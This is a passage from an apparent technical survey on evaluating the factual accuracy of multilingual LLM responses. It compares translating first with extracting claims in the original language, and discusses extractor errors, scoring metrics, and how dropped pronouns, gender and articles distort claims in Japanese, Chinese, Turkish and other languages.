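Reading the English alone won't reveal most of these errors. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes fluency, which a reader can judge from the translation, from adequacy, which can't be judged without the source. A fluent sentence can omit something, reverse a relation, change a name or resolve an ambiguity in the original. *M²PO* (2025), which proposes a way to train translation models, notes that fluent output hides inventions and omissions.

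Standard automatic metrics catch only some of these errors. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) used pairs of translations that differed by one deliberate error to test whether metrics scored the correct version higher. The metrics were inconsistent at detecting omissions and substitutions that changed the meaning, the two faults that do the most harm to a list of claims. Even MetricX24, the best of them, missed some errors.

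Back-translation is a popular check for people who can't read one of the languages. In a translate-first pipeline, it would mean translating the English version of a Korean response back into Korean and comparing the result with the original. Barati and colleagues consider this useful for finding suspicious cases but warn that it can't establish that two texts mean the same thing. The second translation can hide an error in the first. If the English adds a wrong "he" where the Korean had no pronoun, the back-translation may drop it and match the original perfectly.

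Back-translation is a stronger check when people compare the results. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *μ²-Bench*, translated 5,000 English question-and-answer pairs into 11 languages, translated them back with Google Translate, and had annotators compare the two English versions. Unlike a long biography of a president, their questions are short and concern fictitious people, so the translator had less text to get wrong and no real facts with which to "correct" it.

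Question-based metrics come closer to checking individual facts. *AskQE* (2025) generates questions from the source, answers them once from the source and once from a back-translation of the output, and compares the answers. It was tested on English-to-Spanish translations with known errors added. In one configuration, the overlap between answers was 0.697 for spelling mistakes, 0.645 for harmful additions, 0.625 for omissions and 0.577 for altered meanings. *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* (2025) uses a related method to check whole paragraphs with question-and-answer pairs.

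The order is sensible, but the differences are small. A harmless misspelling leaves the overlap far below 1, so a low score for a single translation doesn't prove that a fact has changed. Questions written from the source are also poorly suited to finding additions, because they cover only details in the source.

Comparing complete lists of claims can show both what a translation adds and what it removes. Song and colleagues did this to choose a translator for their work on Wikipedia biographies. They translated the three longest biographies in each of French, Chinese and Azerbaijani with three general language models and two models built for translation, NLLB-200 and M2M100. GPT-5.1 extracted English claims directly from each original and, using the same method, from each translation. A classifier then compared the two lists.

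Recall measures how well the original's claims survive in the translation, and precision measures how well the translation's claims match those in the original. F1 combines the two into one number. The loose version of F1 counts partial matches, such as a birth date that has lost its day and month. The strict version counts only matches where both claims contain the same information. Each cell gives the loose score followed by the strict one, in percent.

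| Translator | Azerbaijani | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 92.1 / 35.1 | 93.8 / 45.5 | 85.7 / 35.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 91.4 / 33.7 | 92.0 / 44.4 | 86.5 / 33.2 |
| Mistral-3.2-24B | 91.0 / 33.4 | 93.8 / 49.0 | 80.9 / 29.2 |
| NLLB-200-3.3B | 87.0 / 31.1 | 84.7 / 42.0 | 55.1 / 14.5 |
| M2M100-1.2B | 71.1 / 15.0 | 86.1 / 42.5 | 63.9 / 17.7 |

The general language models did better in every language, perhaps because they are much larger and can use more of the surrounding text. Chinese was hardest, even though it has far more training text than Azerbaijani. M2M100's F1 score for Azerbaijani combines a precision of 78.6% with a recall of only 64.9%, so the model left out more than it added. Song and colleagues chose Gemma to translate Azerbaijani, Mistral for French and Qwen for Chinese.

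The low strict scores partly reflect variation in the extractor, so they don't mean that translation ruined half the facts or more. When Song and colleagues compared the extractor's claims with human-written lists for single sentences in these three languages, its strict F1 was only 67% to 74%. Two extractions from texts with identical content would therefore often divide the information differently. Running the extractor twice on the same untranslated biography would show how much of the shortfall is due to extraction. GPT-5.1 also had to interpret the foreign text to write the reference claims, so a misreading that it shares with the translator would count as a match.

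The figures also come from only nine biographies, which are unusually long and written by people, so they are a different kind of text from a chatbot's answer. Evaluators can still apply the method to model responses to get the quantities in the score formula. Original claims with no match in the translation give $d$, and translated claims with no match in the original give $a$. If the evaluator then verifies both lists against the same evidence, changed verdicts within matched pairs give $m$ and $r$. A claim that the translator has contradicted outright may not match its translation, and would then appear as one claim lost and another added. A bilingual reader would need to check those pairs, which is far less work than reading every claim.

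## Splitting the original text into claims

An evaluator who skips translation gives the extractor the response exactly as the model wrote it. This rules out translation errors that add, drop or change claims, but the extractor can still make the same errors, and it may handle Bengali less well than English.

### What a native-language extractor does

The procedure is almost the same as in English, except that the worked examples are in the language of the response. For a Korean response, the examples are Korean sentences, each followed by a list of Korean claims. The extractor then writes a similar list for each new sentence.

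Anschütz and colleagues used a more detailed prompt than FActScore's. They told the extractor to split the answer into the smallest meaningful units without breaking up compound phrases, and to decontextualise each fact, for example by replacing pronouns with names. They also told it not to introduce negations that the original lacked. They requested each fact in its original language, with an English translation in a separate field, so an evaluator can verify the English claim and still show a native speaker the original-language version.

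The same model may split the same sentence differently in different languages. In a pilot, Vu and colleagues translated ten English sentences from the original FActScore data and had several models split them. One sentence about a footballer was "He then moved to Olympique Alès in 2003 and Stade Brestois in 2004." GPT-4 wrote these claims:

| Claim, in English | English | Spanish | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
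| He moved to Olympique Alès. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| He moved to Olympique Alès in 2003. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| He moved to Stade Brestois. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| He moved to Stade Brestois in 2004. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Olympique Alès is a team. | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stade Brestois is a team. | Yes | Yes | No |
| He made the two moves in consecutive years. | Yes | No | No |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 4 |

If he had really joined Stade Brestois in 2005, the claim containing 2004 and the claim about consecutive years would both be false. The sentence would score 71% in English, 83% in Spanish and 75% in Arabic, although all three versions contain the same mistake. This is only one sentence, and Gemini Pro, a Google model of the same period, wrote four claims in every language.

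The open models in the pilot were much less reliable. Llama 2 left out the years in Spanish, returned fragments in Arabic and produced mostly placeholder symbols in Bengali. Gemma 7B wrote the same Arabic claim four times. Aya, a model built for multilingual use, returned the sentence unsplit, and BLOOMZ returned nothing.

### Errors in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali

For their main experiment, Vu and colleagues needed text that models had written directly in each language. The older models from the original FActScore study wrote poor Bengali, so GPT-4 and Gemini Pro each produced 100 biographies in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali. The subjects came from several world regions and five levels of popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views.

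Many of the responses were unusable. GPT-4 declined 27 requests and gave one irrelevant answer in Spanish, while in Bengali it declined three and gave 29 irrelevant answers. Its relevant biographies contained an average of 81 claims in Spanish, 62 in Arabic and 46 in Bengali.

Two native speakers of each language labelled the claims as supported or unsupported after an hour of training. Their agreement, corrected for chance and with 1 as perfect, was 0.80 in Spanish and Bengali and 0.73 in Arabic. GPT-4's biographies scored 83% in Spanish, 74% in Arabic and 72% in Bengali when checked against one Wikipedia article in the same language, though the quality of those articles also affects the scores.

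To test decomposition, Vu and colleagues sampled sentences equally from the two models' biographies and looked for six kinds of error:

- Needs merging: a claim is a fragment too vague to check, such as "He played".
- Needs splitting: the list includes "He played for Real Madrid in 2010" but has no separate claim for the club or the year.
- Not grounded: the extractor changes a fact, for example by writing Real Betis where the text has Real Madrid.
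- Duplicated: two claims give the same information, such as "He played for Real Madrid" and "He played soccer for Real Madrid".
- Missing information: the list leaves out an important detail, such as "in 2010".
- Linguistic: the claim has a grammar, spelling or coherence error.

These errors affect the score in different ways. A duplicate claim causes the same verdict to be counted twice. If the list of claims leaves out a date, the verifier never checks it, which helps a response that got the date wrong. An ungrounded claim can reverse a verdict, just as a mistranslation can.

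Vu and colleagues compared three extractors: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each given worked examples in the prompt, and Gemma 7B, which was fine-tuned (trained further) on 42,000 examples of the task. Those examples came from the English FActScore data and were translated into other languages with Google Translate.

| Language and extractor | Merge | Split | Not grounded | Duplicated | Missing | Linguistic | Errors per sentence |
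|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish (192 sentences), GPT-3.5 | 1 | 24 | 0 | 9 | 14 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Spanish, fine-tuned Gemma | 0 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Spanish, GPT-4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Arabic (180 sentences), GPT-3.5 | 1 | 22 | 10 | 2 | 13 | 3 | 0.28 |
| Arabic, fine-tuned Gemma | 0 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 14 | 2 | 0.26 |
| Arabic, GPT-4 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Bengali (175 sentences), GPT-3.5 | 3 | 36 | 19 | 12 | 24 | 8 | 0.58 |
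| Bengali, fine-tuned Gemma | 2 | 22 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Bengali, GPT-4 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0.14 |

GPT-3.5 made more than twice as many errors per sentence in Bengali as in Spanish, a gap far too large to be chance. It changed a fact roughly once every nine sentences in Bengali but never in the Spanish sample. Working in the original language doesn't prevent the extractor from altering claims if it handles that language poorly.

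GPT-4's decline is less certain. It made 15 errors in Spanish and 24 in Bengali. If the errors are independent, the difference in rates is only about 1.7 standard errors. Most of the difference comes from claims that GPT-4 should have split. Without those, it made 0.07 errors per sentence in Spanish and 0.09 in both Arabic and Bengali. An unsplit claim can change the score, but its content is still faithful to the response.

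Poor splitting is also unlikely to explain why GPT-4's Bengali biographies have so few claims. Nine splitting errors in 175 sentences can't account for a drop from 81 claims to 46. The biographies themselves must have contained less information.

Fine-tuning made Gemma, a small model, useful. Before fine-tuning, it repeated itself in Arabic. Afterwards, it made fewer than half as many errors as GPT-3.5 in Bengali, even though its training examples were machine translations. When it split the Arabic sentence about the footballer, however, it still shortened "Olympique Alès" to "Olympique", a name that several French clubs share, so a verifier could easily match the claim to the wrong club.

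All of these extractors date from early 2024. The best evidence on newer ones comes from models that read one language and write claims in another, and from a small study of Czech and Slovak.

### Unrequested English and the cost of tokens

A pipeline that appears to stay in the original language may switch to English when it splits the text into claims. Chataigner and colleagues had Mistral 7B split responses into claims and check them against Wikipedia in the same language as the response. For most of the languages, the model also translated the claims into English without being told to, so the pipeline often compared English claims with evidence in another language. Chataigner and colleagues suggest that fixing this might improve the results.

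The slip also makes the claim counts harder to interpret. For low-resource languages, the extractor found 34 claims per response after GPT-4 had translated the text, and 53 when it worked from the original. For medium-resource languages, it found more after translation (59) than from the original (49). Even for English, where the two set-ups should be nearly identical, the averages were 82 and 103, so something besides the language of the text was affecting the counts.

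Evaluators can reduce the risk by stating the output language in the prompt and writing the worked examples in that language. They should also check the language of the extracted claims. They could do this with a language-identification program, like the one Chataigner and colleagues used to discard responses in the wrong language.

Shafayat and colleagues tried using GPT-3.5 to extract claims directly from French and Korean text, without translating it first. Native Korean speakers thought the Korean claims were reasonably good. The final scores didn't match those of the usual pipeline, and they attributed this to having no French or Korean version of NPM, their second verifier. The trial is mildly encouraging about splitting Korean text into claims, but it didn't measure how accurate the claims were.

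They also found that decomposition in Korean cost much more. Language models process text in tokens, which are often whole words in English but only parts of words in many other languages. Providers usually charge by the token, so the same content can cost more in Korean. The size of the difference depends on the language and the tokenizer. Song and colleagues ran one multilingual tokenizer on parallel texts and found that French needed 1.41 times as many tokens as English, Azerbaijani 1.36 times, and Chinese 0.91 times.

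Translation uses tokens too. Suppose a response would take 1,000 tokens in English and the list of claims is twice as long as the response. A translate-first pipeline writes 1,000 tokens of translation and 2,000 of claims, or 3,000 in total. At the French ratio of 1.41, a native-language pipeline writes slightly fewer, 2,820. Under these assumptions, it writes more only when the ratio is above 1.5. But the extractor also rereads the worked examples with every sentence, and those take more tokens in French than in English.

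Shafayat and colleagues could split English text with Mistral 7B, which was cheaper to use than GPT-3.5. But at the time, they knew of no small open model that could do this across a diverse set of languages.

### Writing English claims directly from the original

Song and colleagues tested direct English extraction by running their five adapted methods on Wikipedia sentences in French, Chinese and Azerbaijani, with English sentences for comparison. All five methods used GPT-5.1, so differences between them come from the prompts and the order of the steps.

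A classifier compared each method's claims with the annotators' corrected lists. The table gives strict F1 scores, which leave out partial matches, in percent.

| Method | How it works | English | French | Chinese | Azerbaijani |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-FactScore | Splits each sentence without using the surrounding text | 27.8 | 35.2 | 26.3 | 39.5 |
| X-DnDScore | Splits first, then adds context to each claim | 11.6 | 16.1 | 16.0 | 22.9 |
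| X-VeriScore | Splits, adds context and leaves out uncheckable material in one step | 46.9 | 52.9 | 42.9 | 55.1 |
| X-FactCheck-GPT | Writes standalone claims, then judges whether the sentence is worth checking | 43.7 | 49.9 | 49.8 | 44.4 |
| X-Claimify | Selects checkable content, resolves ambiguity, adds context and splits over several prompts | 72.4 | 73.6 | 71.9 | 66.8 |

The method affected scores much more than the language did. In every language, the best method scored at least about 44 points higher than the worst, while no method's score varied by more than 14 points between languages. Three of the five methods even did best in Azerbaijani, which has the least training text of the four languages.

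X-DnDScore may score low because it splits a sentence before adding context to each piece separately, which can copy the same background information into several claims. X-Claimify works out the context before it splits, and it is designed not to guess when a sentence is ambiguous. In "John met Paul after he won the award", for example, either man could be the winner, so an extractor that names John may be inventing a fact.

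The language comparison is only approximate because the sentences weren't translations of one another. Song and colleagues chose them separately from different biographies and balanced them only by number of claims. The annotators also agreed less in Azerbaijani, where their lists matched with a strict F1 of 73.9%, compared with 80.3% in English, 81.9% in Chinese and 85.7% in French. X-Claimify's lower score in Azerbaijani may partly reflect sentences that people also found harder to divide.

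The model running the method also made a large difference. Replacing GPT-5.1 with Mistral-3.2-24B in X-Claimify lowered the strict score for Chinese from 71.9 to 45.7. Qwen3.6-27B was the best open model for Azerbaijani, scoring 59.9, higher than its 55.3 for English.

If partial matches also count, the open models come much closer to GPT-5.1 in Azerbaijani. Qwen scored 69.2 and Gemma-4-31B 69.4, compared with 70.5 for GPT-5.1. The open models recovered nearly as much of the content but divided or worded it less like the human lists. These models are several times larger than Mistral 7B, but they can do a job for which Shafayat and colleagues found no suitable small open model in 2024.

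Song and colleagues then ran X-Claimify with GPT-5.1 on 600 complete biographies. The run produced about 36,000 claims in ten hours and cost around $300, or 50 cents per biography. On average, X-Claimify extracted at least one claim from 95% of the Azerbaijani sentences and 97% of the English ones.

None of this shows whether direct extraction is more accurate than translating first. Song and colleagues used directly extracted claims as the reference when they compared translators, so their test couldn't show that direct extraction was less accurate.

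A later experiment compares the two indirectly. Models expanded short English biographies using either a translation of the foreign article or a selection of claims extracted from it. On average, 29.6% of the claims in the finished biographies were unsupported or contradicted when the models used translations, compared with 23.5% when they used extracted claims. But the selection step had removed facts that the English biography already contained, which made the models' task easier. Translation gave the better overall result in one case, when Mistral expanded biographies using Azerbaijani articles. Song and colleagues suspect that the extractor had missed useful facts in those articles.

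### How the reference lists favour some methods

X-Claimify's large lead depends partly on how Song and colleagues built their test. Annotators corrected drafts that GPT-5.1 produced with a pipeline adapted from Claimify, so any of the pipeline's splitting patterns that remained after correction would favour X-Claimify.

The choice of sentences may have helped too. Song and colleagues picked one sentence from each biography, preferring those whose draft claims covered the content well and needed little rewriting. A Claimify-style pipeline already seemed to have handled these sentences well.

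The scoring also penalises overlapping claims, even if all of them are faithful to the text. Suppose the reference list has one claim, "She moved to Paris in 2003", and an extractor writes two:

- She moved to Paris.
- She moved to Paris in 2003.

Under strict matching, only the second claim counts, so precision is 50% and recall is 100%. If partial matches count, both claims are correct but share credit for one reference claim, so precision is 100% and recall is 50%. F1 is 67% either way, even though the extractor omitted no information and added none.

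Vu and colleagues would have treated this example the opposite way, because a list with only "She moved to Paris in 2003" needs splitting by their definition. The same output from an extractor that follows FActScore's style could therefore score well in Vu and colleagues' experiment and badly in Song and colleagues' test. For the same reason, the error rates from 2024 and the F1 scores from 2026 can't be combined to measure progress.

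Counting partial matches reduces the effect of these conventions. Averaged over the four languages, X-VeriScore's F1 rises from 49.5% to 68.3%, while X-Claimify's rises only from 71.2% to 73.7%, so most of X-Claimify's lead over X-VeriScore comes from the form of the claims. X-FactScore is still well behind, at 54.3%, though the penalty for overlapping claims affects this score too.

The finding about language is more reliable because all four sets of reference lists came from the same kind of draft. Any bias towards X-Claimify should therefore be present in English as well as Azerbaijani, so it is less likely to explain the small differences between languages than the large differences between methods.

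### Choosing the number of claims

Even strong models often have difficulty determining how many claims to write. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (Makaiová, Fajčík and Jarolím, 2025) studied reader comments on online news articles. These comments are more informal than a biography and depend more on local knowledge. The study used GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to extract claims, with prompts translated into Czech.

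Each model first listed all the claims in a comment and then kept those worth checking. A program found the best one-to-one pairing between the kept claims and those on a human list. Another language model, Phi-4, rated how similar the claims in each pair were. An unpaired claim scored zero, so writing too many or too few claims lowered a model's score.

On 60 Czech comments, the human lists had 2.17 claims on average. GPT-4.1 wrote 1.65 too many, Claude 1.23 too many and GPT-4o mini 0.43 too many. GPT-4o mini also had the highest similarity score. Makaiová and colleagues then told each model how many claims to write:

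| Model | Similarity without the number | Similarity with the number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.4 | 64.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 41.3 | 66.9 |

When the number of claims was fixed, the ranking reversed, and human judges also preferred the claims from Claude and GPT-4.1. GPT-4o mini had done well mainly because it wrote fewer claims, so it lost fewer marks for extra ones.

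People also disagreed about the number of claims. In a second set of 120 Czech and Slovak comments, two annotators listed about three claims per comment on average, but their lists for the same comment differed in length by about two. One annotator had misunderstood part of the task, and leaving that person out raised the similarity between human lists from 47.7 to 51.8, slightly above the best model's 49.8.

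Some of this disagreement wouldn't arise with FActScore, because the annotators also had to decide which claims the public would care about. They also defined a claim differently, treating "Marie Curie was a physicist and chemist" as one claim if the text presented it as a unit, whereas a FActScore-style extractor would normally write two. The study has no English comparison, so it can't show whether Czech or Slovak made the task harder.

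The study reveals a problem with comparing claims in their original languages. Some annotators wrote in Czech and others in Slovak, so two lists could have the same meaning but different spelling. A metric that counts changed characters gave the human lists a similarity score of only 28.3, lower than for any of the models. Metrics that compare meaning using numerical representations of words handle paraphrases better, but they can miss negation. In Czech, "Jan chodí do práce" means "Jan goes to work", and adding the prefix "ne-" to the verb changes the meaning to "Jan does not go to work". Makaiová and colleagues warn that such a metric will probably rate the two sentences as very similar. If it were used to check an extractor, it could accept a claim that reverses the meaning of the original.

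## Dropped pronouns and other details that English demands

An extractor working in the original language can copy most of each claim from the response, but not a subject that the writer left out, as in the Turkish answer about Orhan Pamuk. Linguists call the missing word a dropped pronoun or zero pronoun, and call languages that allow this omission pro-drop. English seldom allows it, so a translator into English has to decide who the sentence is about.

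### What the verb still reveals

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Zero Pronoun Translation*, divide pro-drop languages into three types:

- In topic pro-drop languages, such as Korean, writers can omit any pronoun that readers can work out from earlier sentences, the situation or general knowledge.
- In partial pro-drop languages, such as Hungarian, writers can omit the subject, and the form of the verb partly shows who it is.
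- In full pro-drop languages, such as Hindi, verbs agree closely with their subjects, and writers freely omit the subject when the context allows.

For scoring, it matters more what a verb reveals in a particular language. Here is "was born in 1952" with the subject left out:

| Language | Sentence | What the verb shows about the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | *1952年に生まれた* | Nothing |
| Turkish | *1952'de doğdu* | Third person, but not gender |
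| Spanish | *Nació en 1952* | Third person singular, but not gender |
| Arabic | *wulida* or *wulidat*, then the year | Third person singular, and male or female |

An Arabic biography can drop the subject without hiding the person's gender, because the verb shows it. But the verb may not show who the subject is. *CorPipe at CRAC 2026* (Straka, 2026) gives the Czech example *Řekl, že nepřijde*, "(He) said that (he) won't come". The first verb is masculine, but the second doesn't show whether the person who won't come is the speaker or someone else.

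### How often it happens

Wang and colleagues estimate that Chinese drops 26% of pronouns in dialogue and 7% in news. They counted pronouns in large collections of paired Chinese and English text. The dialogue, which came from subtitles, had 1.66 million Chinese pronouns and 2.26 million English ones, and the news had 2.27 million and 2.45 million. The percentages show how far the Chinese count falls below the English one, so they also include places where Chinese repeats a name and English uses a pronoun. The difference between dialogue and news is larger per sentence, with about one missing pronoun for every four sentences of dialogue and one for every 18 sentences of news.

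Czech shows a similar pattern. *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2026) lists how many omitted words annotators restored in each dataset. In Czech, the counts work out to 8.4 per 100 words in transcribed conversations and 2.5 per 100 in a collection of mostly newspaper text.

An encyclopedic response should therefore have fewer dropped pronouns than a chat. Neither set of counts covers chatbot biographies, though, and writers most easily leave the subject out when they stay on one person for many sentences, as a biography does. Gaps in a biography also matter more for factual scoring, because the missing word usually refers to the person whose life the evaluator is checking. In text messages, the Chinese pronouns people drop most are "I" and "we", which seldom appear in claims an encyclopedia could confirm.

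### One Japanese example in both pipelines

Suppose a model writes this about a fictional novelist, Satō Kaoru:

「1952年に京都で生まれた。父は医者で、3歳のときに亡くなった。」

Word for word, this is roughly "In 1952 in Kyoto was born. Father was a doctor, and at age three died." Satō is a woman, although Kaoru is a name for both men and women. Her father died when she was three, and everything in the response is true. The Japanese doesn't give her name or gender, and readers must infer who was three.

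In a translate-first pipeline, a good translator writes, "She was born in Kyoto in 1952. Her father was a doctor and died when she was three." The extractor gets four claims (her birth year, her birthplace, her father's job and his death), and the response scores 100%.

A weaker translator writes, "He was born in Kyoto in 1952. His father was a doctor, and he died at the age of three." Since a doctor can't have died at three, a sensible extractor interprets the second "he" as the child and extracts the claim "Satō Kaoru died at the age of three". That claim is false and the response never made it, but it lowers the score to 75%.

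A native-language pipeline has to fill the same gap when it decontextualises the claims. FActScore's extractor receives one sentence at a time, and the second Japanese sentence contains no name. It could produce this claim:

- *3歳のときに亡くなった。* ("Died at age three.")

Without a name, nobody can check that claim. FActScore's verifier does get the name of the response's subject, so it may well take the claim to be about Satō and reject it. The response loses the same point without any translation. An extractor that has the whole response and the name can write a complete claim:

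- *佐藤薫の父は、佐藤薫が3歳のときに亡くなった。* ("Satō Kaoru's father died when Satō Kaoru was three.")

It is therefore useful to compare when each pipeline fills in the missing detail and how much text the model has at that point. A translator given the whole response is better placed than a Japanese extractor given a single sentence, but the native-language pipeline has the advantage if the translator works sentence by sentence and the extractor has the full text.

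Working in Japanese also has the benefit that the claims never need to give Satō's gender, and it keeps the gap visible, so the extractor can flag the subject as uncertain. Once a translator has written "he", nothing in the English shows that the word was a guess. With direct English extraction, the gap is still in the model's input when it writes the English claim, and it can use the name instead of a pronoun.

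### How well models handle the gaps in Chinese

Li, Chen and He (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Know About Chinese Zero Pronouns?*, tested seven models on 172 documents from OntoNotes, a collection that includes news, magazine articles, blogs and telephone calls. Linguists had marked 3,607 dropped pronouns in these documents and linked them to other mentions of the same person or thing. The models had to find the dropped pronouns, decide whether each one referred to anyone in particular, work out who or what it was, and translate the text into English.

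Finding the gaps was hard for the models. The best, DeepSeek-R1, had an F1 score of 38%, and three scored below 7%. When Li and colleagues marked a gap and asked what it referred to, the models were right 25% to 32% of the time.

Six of the seven models also assumed that nearly every dropped pronoun referred to someone or something specific. In the Chinese for "Before entering the room, must take off shoes", the missing subject refers to people in general. If a travel guide contained that sentence, a translator who supplied "he" would create a claim about a particular man.

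For the translation test, Li and colleagues sampled 120 sentences containing 269 dropped pronouns. Two native Chinese speakers fluent in English judged whether the models had translated each pronoun correctly. The models translated between 35% and 44% correctly. Li and colleagues then repeated the test with a prompt warning the model that the text contained dropped pronouns, and again with a marker at each gap that didn't show which pronoun was missing. The table gives the percentage correct for six of the models.

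| Model | Plain text | With a warning | Gaps marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35 | 34 | 43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38 | 37 | 54 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 38 | 40 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44 | 47 | 65 |
| o4-mini | 38 | 50 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36 | 55 | 79 |

DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, reasoning models that work through a problem in writing before they answer, did no better than the others on plain text but gained the most when the gaps left by dropped pronouns were marked. They could then usually work out who was meant. In one conversation, DeepSeek-R1's translation of the plain text had the speaker thinking of an uncle and becoming talkative. With the gaps marked, it attributed both to a third person.

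These results probably understate what a careful pipeline can do today. Li and colleagues left out the most advanced reasoning models because of their cost, and they didn't give the models they tested whole documents to translate. A wrong pronoun also doesn't always lead to a wrong claim. If a biography mentions only one person, the extractor may replace a wrong "he" with the right name.

However, the models also translated only 19% to 39% of the dropped pronouns correctly in newswire, which is more formal. That sample had just 31 dropped pronouns, too few to show that news is harder than conversation, but nothing in it suggests that news is easier. In the larger set of documents, almost all the dropped pronouns in newswire referred to something named elsewhere in the text, as most of those in a biography would.

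### Turkish, Japanese, Korean and Arabic

The best figures for Turkish come from a yearly competition in coreference resolution, the task of finding all the expressions in a text that refer to the same person or thing. Systems have to insert the omitted words and link them to the right person. Novák, Konopík and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Fourth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*, report these F1 scores for dropped pronouns:

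| System | Turkish | Polish | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given examples in the prompt | 40 | 79 | 69 |
| Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuned for the task | 75 | 84 | 86 |
| CorPipe, a specialised system | 84 | 89 | 92 |

Gemini scored low on Turkish mainly because it missed dropped pronouns or linked them wrongly. It recovered only 29% of them, although 63% of those it proposed were right. Some of the shortfall may be due to the competition's annotation rules and unusual output format, which the other two systems had learned from thousands of examples. The organisers warn against concluding that language models are bad at following such references, since chatbots seem to do it well in everyday use.

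In the 2026 competition, the best fine-tuned language model came within three points of the best specialised system across all languages and all kinds of reference. The gap had been 13 points a year earlier. In Turkish, they were nearly level, at 73.1 and 73.5.

The competition's data can't be used to answer the question for Korean, because the annotators didn't mark dropped pronouns in the Korean texts. Those texts come from Wikipedia, so they would otherwise be a good match for encyclopedic responses. Korean writers omit objects as well as subjects, and a translator often has to recover them from other sentences, as *Discourse Dependency* (2026) points out.

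*JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Japanese translation, describes the same two errors as in the Satō example: pronouns of the wrong gender, and people who swap roles in the English. It adds that metrics applied one sentence at a time miss these errors.

*Towards Generating Automatic Anaphora Annotations* (2025) describes a program that converts existing annotations into chains of references. The method was built around English, so its Arabic output left out all dropped subjects. An evaluator who adapts an English extractor to Arabic could have the same problem.

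### Gender, number and articles

Even when the original has a pronoun, English can require a gender that the pronoun doesn't specify. *Translate With Care* (2025) gives the examples of Turkish *o* and Finnish *hän*, which can each mean "he" or "she". *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) explains that a model translating from Basque or Turkish into English has to choose a gender, and that a consistent preference across many sentences reveals a bias.

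*ConGA* (2026) found that when models translated from English into a language that marks gender more often, they usually chose the masculine form if the English left a person's gender open. If translators into English also favor the masculine, they will make more mistakes in women's biographies, and the model being checked could appear less accurate about women than it is.

Many of these mistakes disappear when the extractor replaces pronouns with names, because "Satō Kaoru was born in Kyoto" contains no gendered word. They are more harmful when a paragraph mentions both a man and a woman. If the translator writes "he" for Satō just after mentioning her husband, the extractor may attribute her novels to him.

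Grammatical number causes a similar problem. The Japanese *息子がいる* can mean "has a son" or "has sons". "Has a son" is the safer translation because it is still literally true if Satō has two sons, whereas "has sons" is false if she has only one.

Japanese also has no articles, so *会社の創業者* could be "a founder of the company" or "the founder of the company". If Satō started the company with two partners, a strict verifier may accept "a founder" and reject "the founder". A competent translator can often tell from the surrounding text which is meant, but when the text doesn't settle it, the English will be more specific than the original response. None of the studies in this section measures how often grammatical number or articles change a verdict.

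### Ways to reduce the guessing

Translating the whole response at once gives the translator the earlier sentences, which often show who a dropped pronoun refers to. *One Model to Learn Both* (2019) cites earlier findings that about 23% of dropped pronouns are two or more sentences away from the words they refer to. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a Chinese–English translation system to predict missing pronouns as it translated, then gave it the three preceding sentences as well. In 500 sentences checked by hand, a standard system made 198 errors caused by dropped pronouns, theirs made 91, and adding the preceding sentences reduced that to 74. Their method also improved Japanese translation, but by less.

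That system is far older than today's language models, and more context doesn't help every model. When Li and colleagues increased the context from one sentence on each side to four, DeepSeek-V3.2 got better at finding gaps, but Qwen3-235B improved little on most tasks and got worse at some.

Context can't help if the response never names its subject, as in the two sentences about Satō. But the evaluator knows whom the prompt asked about and can give the translator or extractor that person's name and gender. The evaluator can also ask for names in place of pronouns, as in "Satō's father was a doctor and died when Satō was three." This reads awkwardly, but the extractor would have to put the names in anyway. If the response itself calls Satō "he", the translation should keep the mistake, because the model made it. Neither Li and colleagues nor the two papers led by Wang test this remedy. Its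 main risk is that a model will insert the name it was given wherever a subject is missing, and so attribute the father's death to Satō.

Markers placed by people had the largest measured effect. In the survey's experiments on subtitles, restoring the missing pronouns by hand raised a pronoun-accuracy score from 47 to 87, while a program that restored them automatically raised it only to 50. The program sometimes made translations worse. One Chinese sentence meant "His main research areas are", with "his" left out. The ordinary translator produced "The main research areas are", which is vague but harmless. When the program inserted "I", the translation became "My main research areas are".

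Newer programs are better at finding omitted words. Straka's program finds them with an F1 score of 96% in Spanish and 85% in Turkish, but its training data doesn't mark them in Korean and includes no Japanese or Chinese. For those languages, a warning in the prompt is easier to add, and it raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by 19 points.

Some gaps will remain uncertain, and the extractor can mark them instead of guessing. For the Satō response, it could write both versions of the last claim and flag them as alternatives. The evaluator could then ask a Japanese reader to choose, or report that the score is either 75% or 100%. But a model can flag only the gaps it notices, and even DeepSeek-R1 found just 43% of those in the Chinese documents. Li and colleagues also tried having a language model judge whether dropped pronouns had been translated correctly, but it was too unreliable, so they used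 bilingual annotators. An evaluator would also need bilingual annotators to check at least a sample of responses, including some with no flags.

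## What counts as one fact when words and scripts differ

After filling in a missing subject, the extractor still has to decide how much one claim should contain. Researchers haven't agreed on this even in English. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) calls the definition of an atomic claim "a contentious issue" and proposes its own: an indivisible minimal fact that describes a property of an individual or a relationship between individuals. *PACE* (2026), which looks for hidden conflicts in users' requests, favors larger units. Its prompt defines an atomic fact as one item worth storing in a knowledge base, not the shortest possible fragment, and tells the model to keep closely related details together.

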